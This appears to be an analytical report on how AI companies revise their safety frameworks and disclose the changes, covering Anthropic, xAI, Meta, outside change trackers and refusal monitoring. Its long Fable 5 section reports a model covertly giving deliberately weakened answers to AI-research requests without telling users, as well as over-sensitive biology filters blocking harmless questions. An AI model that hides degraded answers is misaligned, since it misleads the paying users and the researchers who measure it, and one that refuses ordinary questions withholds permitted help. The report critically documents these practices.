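| How fast progress must be | Twice the rate expected without significant help from AI | Twice that rate, and also twice the fastest sustained rate observed without significant help from AI |
| What must follow if the trend continues | It "could lead to" even greater acceleration | It "seems likely to lead to" even greater acceleration |
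| Alternative way to reach the threshold | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost | Unchanged |

Both edits raised the threshold. The old rule required the actual rate of progress to be at least twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The new rule requires it to be at least twice the larger of that expected rate and the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The new threshold is never lower than the old one, and it is higher whenever the observed rate is larger than the expected rate.

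Suppose AI used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale, and without AI's help it would now have slowed to 5. With AI's help, it continues at 10. This counts as a doubling under the old rule, because 10 is twice 5. Under the new rule, progress would have to reach 20 points a year.

In the changelog at the back of version 3.4, Anthropic explains that people had asked whether the threshold would count as crossed if progress was constant or slowing, but dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic says it would not, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, where AI speeds up AI research more and more, and steady progress might not accelerate. It adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

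That explanation is good because it lets readers see which cases the new rule excludes and decide whether they agree. They might object, for example, that a company whose progress depends mostly on AI already faces many of the dangers the threshold was written for, even if the overall pace hasn't changed. But the explanation appears on the last two pages of a 21-page document, and the summary on the web page doesn't make clear whether the threshold rose or fell. The same thing happened with versions 2.1 and 3.1, so anyone who follows the policy is better off reading the changelog in the document than relying on the web page.

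Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions. The two remaining promises to delay development also apply only to models that have crossed it. A higher threshold can therefore postpone both the review requirement and the promises.

Any postponement was short, because Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic could have met the threshold this way before the July edit, because version 3.1 already covered a doubling that it either observed or expected.

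Any rate of progress that meets the new rule would also have met the old one, so Anthropic might have reached the threshold earlier under version 3.1. The August 14 Risk Report falls in the period when this could have affected the result. For that report, Anthropic also used another change from version 3.4, which lets it assess its risks as of a date up to 30 days before publication, to avoid rushed analysis of recent developments. Anthropic chose July 15, the earliest date allowed.

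The November announcement exposed a gap in the current wording. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the research threshold, but Anthropic can now meet that threshold by expecting a certain rate of progress, which isn't a property of any one model. Version 3.4 doesn't specify which models count as highly capable in that case, so it's unclear which reports need an outside review. As of November 13, Anthropic hadn't published a version that clarifies this.

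## Meta, xAI and other developers: which of them keep a public version history

Meta and xAI each keep an incomplete record of changes. Meta ended the second version of its framework with a fairly frank changelog, but didn't link to the first version there. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has left five successive versions of its safety policy on its servers, but the recent ones have no changelog.

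| Version | Old text on the developer's site? | Changelog? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 3, 2025 | Unclear. An outside archive has a copy. | Not needed | To keep Meta's Seoul commitment |
| Meta, version 2, April 7, 2026 | Current version | Yes, with six items | Protections should "keep pace" with more capable AI. No reasons for single changes. |
| xAI draft, February 10, 2025 | Yes | Not needed | First draft |
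| xAI draft, February 20, 2025 | Yes | No | None |
| xAI, August 20, 2025 | Yes | None in its first nine pages | None |
| xAI, December 30, 2025 | Yes | No | None, but xAI states that the text complies with California law |
| xAI, June 30, 2026 | Latest known version | No | None |

### xAI's honesty limit

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) proposed limits on how a model could score on several public tests. One test was MASK, which measures honesty by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI followed the first draft ten days later with a second *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), and had a finished version, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025), in August. In December it renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and it rewrote it in June as the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*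 (2026).

| xAI version | Rule on MASK |
|---|---|
| Both February 2025 drafts | "<X% lying on MASK (e.g. <50%)" |
| August 2025 | To deploy a system, xAI requires "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" |
| December 2025 | The same sentence, word for word |
| June 2026 | No mention of MASK, and no number |

xAI's February rule was a placeholder. The company planned to publish an updated version within three months but took six. The August rule set an actual requirement, but a lenient one, since a model could lie in 499 of 1,000 test cases and still pass.

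A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The August text contains no such exception. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the rule was "not conditional on capabilities or use case".

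xAI could have added the exception in December, when it revised the document anyway, but it left the sentence alone. Comparing the two versions would therefore suggest that nothing had happened to the rule, although xAI had already released a model that broke it as written. The test itself could also change without an edit to the framework. In April 2026, while the December rule was still in force, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported using "a modified version" of MASK. Changing the questions can make a fixed limit easier or harder to meet.

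In June 2026 xAI removed the limit and its only other numerical condition for deployment, that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The previous December it had planned to "add additional thresholds". It now applies "risk acceptance criteria" to each risk and reviews "risk tiers", but doesn't publish either. The Future of Life Institute found that summer that updated frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, and xAI's is an example.

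xAI gave no reason for dropping the numbers. It may have been adapting the framework to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it cites in footnotes. But that wouldn't explain the deletion, because the code, as quoted by METR, asks companies to define risk tiers that "are measurable". xAI may have kept its numbers in an internal document, where outsiders can't use them.

The MASK limit was probably not much of a safeguard. The LessWrong post called xAI's thresholds nearly meaningless and argued that meeting them was little evidence of safety. But unlike a promise to keep risks "acceptable", the limit could be checked against a published score, which is how critics caught the breach in August 2025.

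In June, xAI also added a requirement for a full risk assessment at least once a year and made evaluations a precondition for public release. In December it had judged its models less capable at cyberattacks than a human professional, but in June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help. A changelog would have been an obvious place to note this large reassessment.

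xAI has also weakened what it promises about disclosure. In the February drafts it undertook to make "any material changes" to its tests or thresholds public "within a reasonable period". In August and December it wrote that it "intend[ed] to publish updates" to the framework. In June it promised only to review the framework periodically. One could argue that posting a new file makes the changes public, but readers have to find them by comparing the files.

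xAI calls both February drafts its "first draft iteration" and dates them only in the file names, so readers have little to help them tell the two apart. Yet the second added an exception to the rule on dangerous requests, allowing Grok to respond if the information was "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". The exception is defensible because refusing to repeat a search result protects few people, but a model can also gather scattered facts that would take a searcher weeks to find. xAI kept the exception through December and left it out in June, again without a note.

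### Meta's "Stop" becomes "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta published its first framework a week before xAI published its first draft. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) described Meta's framework as fulfilling the commitment the company had made in Seoul. The framework sorted models into three levels of risk. At the highest level, called critical, Meta would "stop development" if it couldn't mitigate the risk.

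Fourteen months later, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The changelog at the back lists the main change as "Critical threshold changed from 'Stop' to 'Develop with Mitigations.'" The next level down changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Few entries in OpenAI's log are this direct about a softened promise.

The labels make the change look larger than it was, as a comparison with Meta (2025) shows.

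| Critical threshold | Meta, February 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models reach it | Those that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack scenario, if Meta can't mitigate the risk | The same, and also those whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario |
| First step | Pause development and investigate | No separate pause |
| When development may continue | When Meta has identified adequate mitigations, or has found that other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe | When Meta has implemented and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
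| Who has access to the model | "a small number of experts" | Whoever the "heightened access controls" allow |

The old rule let Meta resume work on a critical model, so "Stop" never meant a permanent halt. The new rule requires working safeguards, which is stricter than the old requirement only to identify them. But Meta no longer promises to pause first, and it dropped the specific limit on access. The table of thresholds in version 2 is also vaguer than the text around it, because it allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

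Meta's switch from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" addresses an earlier complaint. In 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that Meta was using subtle language to narrow its thresholds and that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. Meta describes the new phrase as its main standard for both the high and critical levels, which slightly overstates the change. The old high level already relied on "significant uplift", which is close to a substantial contribution, and a model that is dangerous only once people can use it must still "uniquely enable" a scenario to count as critical.

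Meta gives no reason for any of these changes in the changelog, although it promises in the same document that each update will include "a justification for the modification, as recorded in the change log". That promise could be read as applying only to later updates, but Meta could already have kept it in this changelog, which appears 4 pages after the promise.

Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the day after the date in the changelog, described the framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". It mentioned the new section on loss of control and the new safety reports, but not that Meta had removed "Stop", so someone who relied on it would have thought that every rule had become stricter.

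The changelog has gaps too. Meta doesn't list any of these changes:

- In 2025 Meta wrote that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". In 2026 it still describes sharing model weights as good for transparency, but no longer states that intention. Developers who build on Meta's open models would want to know this, whether or not open release is safe.
- Meta covers only catastrophes that people couldn't already cause with existing tools. It now leaves general-purpose AI out of those existing tools. Suppose a rival's chatbot already lets a small group carry out a certain attack. Under the 2025 wording, Meta could have excluded that attack as nothing new. Under the 2026 wording, it can't.
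- One cybersecurity outcome used to require a model to break into a corporate network with best-practice protection. Typical protection is now enough, but the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

The second change makes the framework stricter, and the third goes both ways, so careless summarizing seems the likeliest explanation, as with OpenAI's log.

Meta also added a MASK limit in version 2, less than three months before xAI deleted one. For models that reach certain levels of ability, Meta gives "at least 40% on MASK" as an example of an acceptable score. If that figure is the share of honest answers, it is looser than xAI's old rule. Meta calls its thresholds examples and says it may revise them, so it's unclear how far the number binds the company.

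### Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Zhipu AI

METR listed published frameworks from Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia in March 2025 and again in December. In December, it gave version numbers only for Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. METR's comparison covers each company's policy on updates, but not whether the company keeps a changelog or old versions of its framework, so the table leaves those points open.

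| Developer | Known versions | Old text on the developer's site? | Changelog? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | One by March 2025, and one dated February 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established for the 2026 changes |
| Amazon | One by March 2025 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Nvidia | One by March 2025 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
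| Zhipu AI (China) | None on METR's December 2025 list | No known text | No known text | No known text |

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says the company expects to revise the document "significantly over time" as AI and risk management advance, but this statement doesn't explain any particular change. Zhipu AI promised a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's December list includes no Chinese developer.

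### What a missing history costs

When a company overwrites its old safety framework with a new one, links in earlier news stories lead to the new version. Copies saved by outsiders are then the only evidence of what the company promised before, and the company can question whether those copies are accurate or complete.

The evidence for the main promise in Meta's first framework is good, but the evidence for the details is weaker. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the framework, and METR separately quoted the "stop development" sentence with its page number. Meta's changelog also confirms that the threshold used to be "Stop".

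AGORA describes its copy of Meta's old framework as unofficial and leaves out most of the footnotes. It labels the text "Version 1.1", while Meta lists only one version from 2025, so there may have been a slightly different version 1.0. In its changelog, Meta quotes the old framework as covering models "that exceed" the most advanced ones, but AGORA's copy has "match or exceed" in the section on scope. Under the first wording, a model that only equaled its best rivals would fall outside the framework. Meta may have been quoting another passage, misquoting its own text, or using a different version. A link to the original file would probably settle the question.

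Outside copies also depend on someone saving the right page. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) is part of an entry called "Meta Frontier AI Framework", but the tracker saves Meta's February 2025 news post. In August 2026 it detected a change to the post's "Related News" section. Meta could rewrite the framework without changing the post, and the entry would not show it.

xAI avoided this problem by giving each version its own file, usually with the date in the name. That is why anyone can still trace the honesty limit from placeholder to rule to deletion, even though xAI never announced the last step in the framework itself.

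## Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research requests and their reversal

Most of the changes described so far stayed in place despite criticism, but in June 2026 Anthropic reversed part of a new policy the day after publishing it. The policy appeared in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the report on the models' tests, risks and safeguards that Anthropic published when it released them. Under the policy, Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. After protests, Anthropic agreed to tell users but kept the restriction.

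### A paragraph on page 13

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to vetted partners. Fable 5 came with new classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for possible misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead. "Users will be informed whenever this occurs," Anthropic wrote. Anthropic listed these categories in its launch post, which Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

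That list left out a fourth limit, which Anthropic described on page 13 of the 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples included designing AI chips and building systems that train a model across many computers. "Unlike our interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry", Anthropic wrote, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

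Fable 5 would still answer such a request, but less well. Anthropic said it could weaken the answer by altering the user's prompt, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or applying a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of parameters. It estimated that these measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

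Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) both incorrectly described Fable 5 as silently passing requests to a less capable model, although Anthropic had ruled that out in the card. The difference matters to customers because they can test how good Opus 4.8 is, but they had no way to test a deliberately weakened Fable 5.

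Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, and its terms of service already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models. In the passage giving these reasons, Anthropic didn't explain why users shouldn't know when the limits applied to them.

### What researchers and customers objected to

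A commenter in the *System Card* thread on Hacker News, a technology forum, quoted the passage 52 minutes after the thread opened. Jonathon Ready soon highlighted it in a post that Willison shared, and Fortune was covering the protests by the next day. Anthropic had described the hidden limits itself, so nobody had to compare two versions of a text to find them.

The most common complaint was about trust. Lambert called an AI model that became less capable without its user being informed "categorically misaligned". Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), twice the price of the current Opus models. A customer could therefore have paid for Anthropic's best public model and got a weakened answer. The limits affected few requests, but any customer doing related work might suspect that they had caused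 a bad answer.

Critics also worried that hidden limits could prevent academics from measuring the model properly, according to Understanding AI. People who study the risks of AI need to measure how much a model can speed up AI development. Suppose a university team tests Fable 5 on 100 training infrastructure tasks. The model could solve 70 without the hidden limits but solves only 40 with them. The team would publish a score of 40 and might greatly underestimate this ability.

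Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its top model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the restriction would hold back research on AI for diseases such as cancer.

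Howard's and Neyshabur's objections would also apply to a visible limit, but Lambert objected mainly to the limit being hidden. He considered the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and asked why the company hadn't built one for AI research.

### What Anthropic reversed and what it kept

Late on Wednesday, June 10, Anthropic announced that it would do roughly what Lambert had suggested. It told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

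Willison also reproduced a longer explanation from ClaudeDevs, an Anthropic account on X. ClaudeDevs wrote that users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so Anthropic has to spend time making it robust. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake). It had chosen the hidden version to get the model out "quickly and safely". This is a good rationale because it identifies what the company gained by hiding the limits and what it would lose by showing them, though it would have been more useful in the original card.

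| | June 9 | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of restricted work | Pretraining pipelines, training infrastructure, AI chip design | The same |
| What users of Anthropic's apps get | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8, with a notice |
| What developers get through the API, which connects their software to the model | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | A refusal with a reason, or an answer from another model if they have set this up |
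| Estimated share of traffic | About 0.03% | None given in the revised passage |

The restriction was still in force in the autumn. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Refusals and fallback*, lists "frontier_llm" as a category of refusal. Anthropic charges for a refusal in this category even if the model hasn't produced any output, to deter people who try to get around its safeguards at scale. It doesn't charge for the equivalent refusals in cybersecurity. Anthropic says it charges only in categories where it measures few false positives. If so, making the limits visible may have reduced accuracy less than Anthropic feared in June, when it warned users to expect more false positives.

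Anthropic gave different audiences different reasons for the restriction. In the system card, it emphasized the pace of AI development and the safety of other developers' models. Its spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the US and its allies had an edge in advanced chips and software, and that Anthropic didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode it. In the developer guide, Anthropic mentions only that its commercial terms restrict the development of competing models. All three reasons could be true, but they would justify different rules. For example, a rule about the overall pace of AI might need to cover an American university, but a rule about foreign adversaries wouldn't.

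### How the system cards record the change

Anthropic published a revised system card on June 11 with a changelog at the front. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has an entry on the replaced safeguard that even records the removal of the word "further" from one section and links to a ClaudeDevs post on X.

Yet the entry omits the most important fact, that Anthropic had planned to hide the limits from users. It records only that the safeguard now "triggers fallback to an Opus model". A later section describes the old version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", again without mentioning the concealment. The changelog also doesn't reproduce the old wording or list the removal of the 0.03% estimate. Someone who read only the revised card would learn that Anthropic had replaced a safeguard, but would need the link or an outsider's quotation to understand why people had protested.

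Anthropic kept some information it could easily have deleted. It disclosed that early prototypes of the hidden limits had caused "repeated reasoning failures" and signs of apparent distress in the model, though the version it launched did not increase those signs. A later copy of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) keeps the June 11 entry in its change log and adds corrections from June 25.

The September 1 card for the next model, Claude Fable 5.1, is less informative on this point. The contents list in that *System Card* (2026) no longer has a section on new safeguards, and the summary and introduction give biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted subjects but don't mention AI development. The limit does apply to Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. That page describes the restricted work as "a narrow set"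 of tasks, including training infrastructure, chip design and low-level software for certain non-standard chips. Users can still learn about the restriction, but the clearest description is now on a web page that Anthropic can overwrite, as it did with its transparency hub.

### Why the criticism worked

Anthropic might have reversed the limits quickly because the people affected were paying customers, the fix was easy, and news coverage was fast.

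The best evidence for the second explanation is that critics made two demands and Anthropic met only the first. Some wanted to know when the limits applied. Others wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction, including Willison, who welcomed the reversal but thought this would be "a whole lot better". Both groups included customers, and the same articles covered both demands, so neither customer pressure nor press coverage explains the different outcomes. How much Anthropic would have had to give up might explain them. It could meet the first demand and keep its restriction by using its existing system for passing flagged requests to Opus 4.8, whereas meeting the second would have meant giving up the restriction's purpose.

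Another possible explanation is that critics who disagreed about the restriction agreed that Anthropic shouldn't have hidden it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the hidden limits a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using its best models to develop rivals. Goldman reported that the critics included both opponents of Anthropic's closed approach and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. A company probably finds a complaint harder to resist when its usual allies share it.

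A change to Fable 5's biology filter allows a rough comparison. At launch, the filter was so sensitive that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus, Understanding AI found. According to Silicon Canals, on the same evening that Anthropic promised to make the AI research limits visible, it acknowledged that its safeguards were too strict, but it linked the biology fix to better classifiers. It updated the biology classifier eight weeks later, on August 6. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* told users to expect far fewer switches on everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, so the update did little to help professional biologists.

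Both cases involved similar customers and early publicity, but the biology fix required new technical work and took far longer. This fits the idea that the effort a fix requires affects how quickly a company responds. It is weaker evidence that criticism caused the change, because Anthropic had told Fortune at launch that it expected to block some harmless requests and was already working on improvements.

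Pressure from paying customers doesn't seem to be necessary for a reversal. Anthropic put the White House commitments back on its transparency hub after a watchdog group complained, and it reworded two passages in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy after readers found them unclear. Both fixes took little effort, but neither is known to have come within a day or two, so pressure from customers may have made Anthropic act faster in June. Anthropic also had an unusual reason to protect its reputation, since it had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month.

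Fast coverage isn't enough to make a company reverse a policy change. On the day Google announced its new AI Principles, reporters revealed that the company had dropped its weapons pledge, but Google never restored it. Doing so would have limited which military contracts it could accept.

Being easy to fix isn't enough to get a problem fixed either. OpenAI could add the missing entry on fine-tuned models to its Preparedness Framework's changelog in one sentence, but it hasn't. Embarrassment may be part of the reason. The omission also affected customers much less directly than a model that might secretly be giving them worse answers.

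A quick reversal therefore seems most likely when many people with influence over a company want the same thing and the company can grant it without giving up its main goal. But this conclusion rests on a handful of cases. The two changes to Fable 5 involve one company and one model, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI would respond to similar pressure.

The June protest was also possible only because Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limits. Without that disclosure, users might have noticed some poor answers but would have struggled to show that the company had weakened them on purpose. Another developer could learn from the episode that it should tell users about such limits, or that it should not mention them in its system card. Lambert credited Anthropic with a quick change but wrote that it did "not fully address the trust that has been broken".

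## How outside trackers detect policy changes

Anthropic itself disclosed Fable 5's hidden limits, but often only outside trackers find unannounced changes. Some trackers run programs that check hundreds of pages a day, while others depend on one person or a small team reading closely.

### From a web page to an alert

ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified* describes how one commercial tracker works. The basic steps would suit almost any policy page.

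1. **Fetch the page.** A program downloads each document on a schedule, which at ConductAtlas is once a day. Many pages assemble their text only after they open, so the program uses a "headless" browser, which loads pages in the usual way but without a screen.
2. **Strip out the moving parts.** A second program, called an extractor, tries to remove menus, banners and links to other articles so that only the document remains. This is hard to do well because websites arrange their pages differently and redesign them often.
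3. **Save a dated snapshot with a hash.** The tracker stores the original file with the time and the web address. It also computes a SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters that works like a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. If today's hash matches the last one, the program notes that it checked the page and stops there.
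4. **Run a diff.** If the hashes differ, a program compares the two texts and marks what changed.
5. **Classify the result.** ConductAtlas uses Anthropic's Claude models to rate clauses as high, medium or low in severity.
6. **Have a person read it.** Someone has to decide whether the meaning changed, and whether the company told anyone.

Trackers can automate every step except the final review by a person, and they sometimes skip that review. In its entry for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, ConductAtlas labels the summary as written by a model and "not read by a person". It has also stopped showing some clauses of the policy that it had published earlier, and it records each withdrawal in a public log.

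The hash also helps settle later arguments about what a page used to contain. If a tracker altered a saved copy, the copy would no longer match the published hash. However, a dishonest tracker could replace both the copy and the hash, so a copy held by someone else is better evidence. ConductAtlas therefore links to a copy in the Wayback Machine where one exists.

ConductAtlas publishes two hashes for Anthropic's policy, one of the extracted text and one of the original file. If only the file's hash changes, the company has probably changed the layout but not the wording.

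### How a diff finds the changed words

When a company edits a sentence of its framework, the program splits both versions into words and finds the longest series of words that appears in both, in the same order. It marks the remaining words in the old version as removed and those in the new version as added.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Old text | We will pause training until safeguards are ready. |
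| New text | We may pause training until key safeguards are ready. |
| Words in both, in order | We, pause, training, until, safeguards, are, ready |
| Only in the old text | will |
| Only in the new text | may, key |
| Diff | We ~~will~~ **may** pause training until **key** safeguards are ready. |

The diff marks three words, but the reader has to work out that "may" turns a promise into an option and that "key" lets the company resume before all its safeguards are ready. The diff would also have marked three words, two removed and one added, if the company had only shortened "We will" to "We'll", which means the same thing.

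If a company moves a paragraph of its policy without editing it, a simple diff marks the paragraph as deleted in one place and added in another. A reader who sees the deletion may think that the company has dropped a promise when it has only moved it.

### The main trackers

The Midas Project, which noticed that Anthropic's White House commitments were missing, runs a dashboard called Watchtower. Watchtower focuses on safety frameworks more than the other trackers described here. Gallagher, who writes for the group, says it covers both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them.

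To find violations, trackers have to read the policies and question the companies as well as save copies. On February 12, 2026, for example, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", so The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model all along, though this is an inference.

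The group's Seoul Tracker, which has a narrower purpose, records whether companies kept the Seoul commitments they signed. In February 2025, just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept their commitments.

AI Lab Watch was mainly a scorecard of what AI companies were doing about safety. Its review of OpenAI's framework found promises that the company had "ignored". Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the site as "unincorporated, unfunded" and the work of one person. According to a notice on the site, Stein-Perlman had stopped maintaining it as of September 2025 but might return or hand it to someone else.

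Open Terms Archive is closer to a pure archive. Its collection for generative AI in the EU tracks 56 documents from 12 services and has checked them twice a day since November 11, 2025. The checks run from a server in Bremen, Germany, which matters because companies sometimes publish different terms for different regions. Open Terms Archive invites the public to add documents, write memos on changes and restore documents that its programs can no longer capture properly. A research group at the University of Bremen reuses the data in its own archive.

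ConductAtlas tracks 838 documents from more than 360 companies and services, according to its *About* page. It funds this work through subscriptions. Most of the documents are privacy policies and terms of service. In October 2026, its *AI governance observatory* listed 59 AI platforms, with 17 documents from OpenAI and eight from Anthropic. The only document listed for Google DeepMind was still labeled "Monitoring pending".

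The Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, is the usual backup for all of these. It saves copies of web pages, and anyone can ask it to save one. It doesn't monitor policies for changes, so someone has to suspect an edit and look up the copies from before and after. If consecutive copies of a page date from January and April, they can't show on which day in between the text changed.

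Even a list that someone updates by hand can be useful. METR puts a "Last updated" date next to some of the frameworks in its index. Readers who notice a new date know to check that framework, although the date doesn't show what changed.

### Twenty-two changes to one page

These programs can produce a lot of noise, as ConductAtlas' record of one OpenAI page shows. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a short announcement of its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California and EU rules. ConductAtlas saved its first snapshot of the page on July 4, and by September 30 its *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) had 22 more entries, about one every four days.

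ConductAtlas rated 15 of these entries "low" and marked two more "No material change detected". None of the 17 involves the framework's rules. For the last five entries, the timeline gives only the number of sentences that changed. These six entries are typical of the rest:

| Date in 2026 | What changed on the page | How ConductAtlas described it |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | The title line disappeared and the word "Loading…" appeared | A formatting or technical change |
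| July 13 | An audio player appeared | In one record, a "key clause" affected. In the timeline, no material change. |
| July 21 | A new article went to the top of the reading list, and the oldest dropped off | The new article replaced one about teenagers |
| August 11 | Another new article went to the top of the list | The framework "now leads with" the article |
| September 5 | "Loading…" disappeared and an error message about video appeared | An editorial and technical adjustment |
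| September 9 | The title disappeared again, "Loading…" came back and the reading list changed | A change to formatting and to the choice of articles |

ConductAtlas recorded several edits to an OpenAI page that OpenAI probably didn't make. ConductAtlas (2026) shows the word "Loading…" added on July 6, and the tracker's timeline shows it removed on July 10 and added again on July 12. ConductAtlas (2026) shows it removed on September 5, and ConductAtlas (2026) shows it added again on September 9. Most likely, the tracker's browser sometimes saved the page before it had finished loading.

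Some of the AI-written descriptions were also wrong. The before-and-after text that ConductAtlas (2026) published for July 21 shows that the article about teenagers had only moved from first place to second, and that the article that dropped off the list was about a bug bounty. The ConductAtlas (2026) description for August 11 is worse because it presents a link at the foot of a web page as the opening of the framework. A customer who saw only that sentence might think that OpenAI had rewritten its rules to put cybersecurity first. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the record of the July 13 change, lists the audio player under "Key Clauses Affected", although it also correctly states that the framework itself did not change.

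ConductAtlas has since corrected at least one entry. On October 7 it introduced a new extractor that leaves out page titles, navigation and lists of related articles. The new extractor produced identical texts from the two snapshots behind the September 5 entry. ConductAtlas' *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) withdrew the entry the next day as "an artifact of how we read the page". Most of the other low-rated entries would probably be withdrawn under the same test. ConductAtlas published the correction and the reason for it, which OpenAI has not done for the entries missing from its changelog.

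Noise like this leads people to stop reading alerts. If all 17 of the OpenAI documents that ConductAtlas follows changed as often as this page, a subscriber would get about four alerts a day, and might well be deleting them unread by the time any concerned a real loosening. A stricter extractor reduces the noise, but it could also discard a footnote or text box as decoration. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both put important changes in footnotes.

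### The PDF behind the page

ConductAtlas logged 22 changes to OpenAI's page, but it could have missed a change to the framework itself. The page that OpenAI published on May 28 is a few paragraphs long and links to the framework, a 20-page PDF at a different web address.

If OpenAI rewrote a clause in the PDF and uploaded the new file to the same address, the tracker would record no change, because the announcement's text and hash would stay the same. The tracker might even miss the PDF moving to a new address, because the extracted text includes the link's words but not its URL.

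Readers would also have trouble noticing the change on their own, since the text of the PDF has no version number or date. In it, OpenAI promises to record material updates in a changelog and publish the changelog within 30 days, but an update that OpenAI doesn't consider material may never get an entry.

The remedy is to fetch the PDF as well as the page. Any edit to the PDF would change its hash, but so would saving the same text again from a different program, so the tracker would still have to extract the text and run a diff. ConductAtlas already stores PDFs for some documents, so it could close this gap by adding the PDF's address to its list. Its entry for Meta's framework, which tracks a news post, has the same gap.

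### Changes in a model's behavior

A company can also change what its model will do without editing any document. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system for detecting such changes by repeatedly giving models the same requests and counting refusals.

Researchers in one study started with 401 topics that the Pew Research Center uses in its public opinion studies and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these 421 topics, always using the same saved revision of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results. They then sent each page to a model with the instruction "repeat after me". Wikipedia's text is fairly neutral and the task is easy, so a refusal suggests that something about the subject or wording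 triggered a safeguard.

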